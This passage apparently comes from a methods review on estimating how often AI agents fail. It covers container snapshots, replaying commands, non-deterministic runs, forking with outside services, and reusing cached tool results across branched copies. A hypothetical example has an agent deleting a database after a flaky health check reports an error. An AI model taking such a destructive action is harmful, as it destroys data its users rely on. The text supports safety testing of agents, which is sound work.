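Occasional snapshots remove most of the replay time. Shen and colleagues saved a container image every five steps up to step 50 and every ten steps after that, then replayed the steps in between. To copy the sandbox at step 34, they would restore the step 30 snapshot and replay four commands. At Zhu and colleagues' average of 16.8 seconds of tool time per step, that replay takes just over a minute, compared with nine and a half minutes from the start. Huang and colleagues also replay from snapshots, but they take fewer of them to save memory and run the replay while the model is writing.

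Replay works only if the commands give the same results each time. Shen and colleagues compared the output and changed files with the original record after every step, ignoring differences such as timestamps. Only 70 of 94 runs matched throughout. The other 24 typically printed random values or listed things in a different order, and half of them had diverged by step 17. Shen and colleagues replaced these 24 with other runs.

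A tester estimating P cannot safely exclude runs with unpredictable commands, because those runs may fail more or less often than the rest. Saving an image of the sandbox when a run reaches the level avoids the problem, at least for files.

Their experiment continued 47 failed runs from many points, 15,576 times in all (about 331 copies per run), to estimate the agent's chance of success at each point. Most of the measured chances were well above 1 in 100. Estimating the chance of rare failures would require multiple levels of branching as well as many copies.

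Neither snapshots nor replay can undo what an agent has done outside the sandbox. If a run has sent an email or placed an order on a live website, every replay does it again, and a copy from a later snapshot starts with it already done. Huang and colleagues close outside connections when they fork and let each copy open its own. In their web tests, the shopping site and its database ran in the same container as the browser, so a fork copied them too. A tester who can't run a service inside the sandbox can still copy runs before those runs change anything in the service.

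### Reusing tool results between copies

Copies of one run often make the same next call, such as opening the same file. Huang and colleagues' system stores tool results in a tree that begins at the start of a task, where each branch is a sequence of calls. A run that repeats an earlier run's calls with the same arguments gets the stored results immediately. The system sets up a separate sandbox for a copy only when the copy makes a call that isn't in the tree.

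They tested this while training Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that reads screenshots, on desktop tasks. In the first round of training, 40% of tool calls got their results from the store or from calls that the system had guessed and run early. By the third round it was 65%, because the store then held results from earlier rounds. A round took 20.8 minutes with neither technique, 19.2 with guessing alone, and 17.0 with both.

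A tester who runs each task once with one version of the model has no earlier rounds to draw on, so the first round's 40% is the better guide. Naive Monte Carlo can save this time too, because the hits in the first round came from separate runs of the same task that happened to begin with the same calls. If tools take 40% of a run and 40% of that time is saved, a naive run becomes 16% shorter. If the copies got no hits of their own, the gain from branching would fall by up to 16%.

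Reusing a call's stored result is harmless if the call always gives the same result, but if the result is random, copies that share it become more alike. Suppose ten copies of an agent are about to run an unreliable health check that reports an error one time in ten, and the agent deletes the database only if it sees an error. If each copy runs the check, the tester gets ten independent results. If the copies share one stored result, either all of them delete the database or none do, and the variance of the pass rate is ten times as high.

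The estimate stays correct on average as long as the tester does not choose stored results based on what they led to. Reusing results from runs that ended in the failure would bias it, just as choosing runs by their endings does. Huang and colleagues found the same average reward with and without reuse, which suggests that reuse did little harm in training, but the average could stay about the same even if the rate of a rare failure changed. A tester can get most of the benefit at little risk by reusing only the results of calls that read fixed data, such as files that no run has changed, and running all other calls again in each copy.
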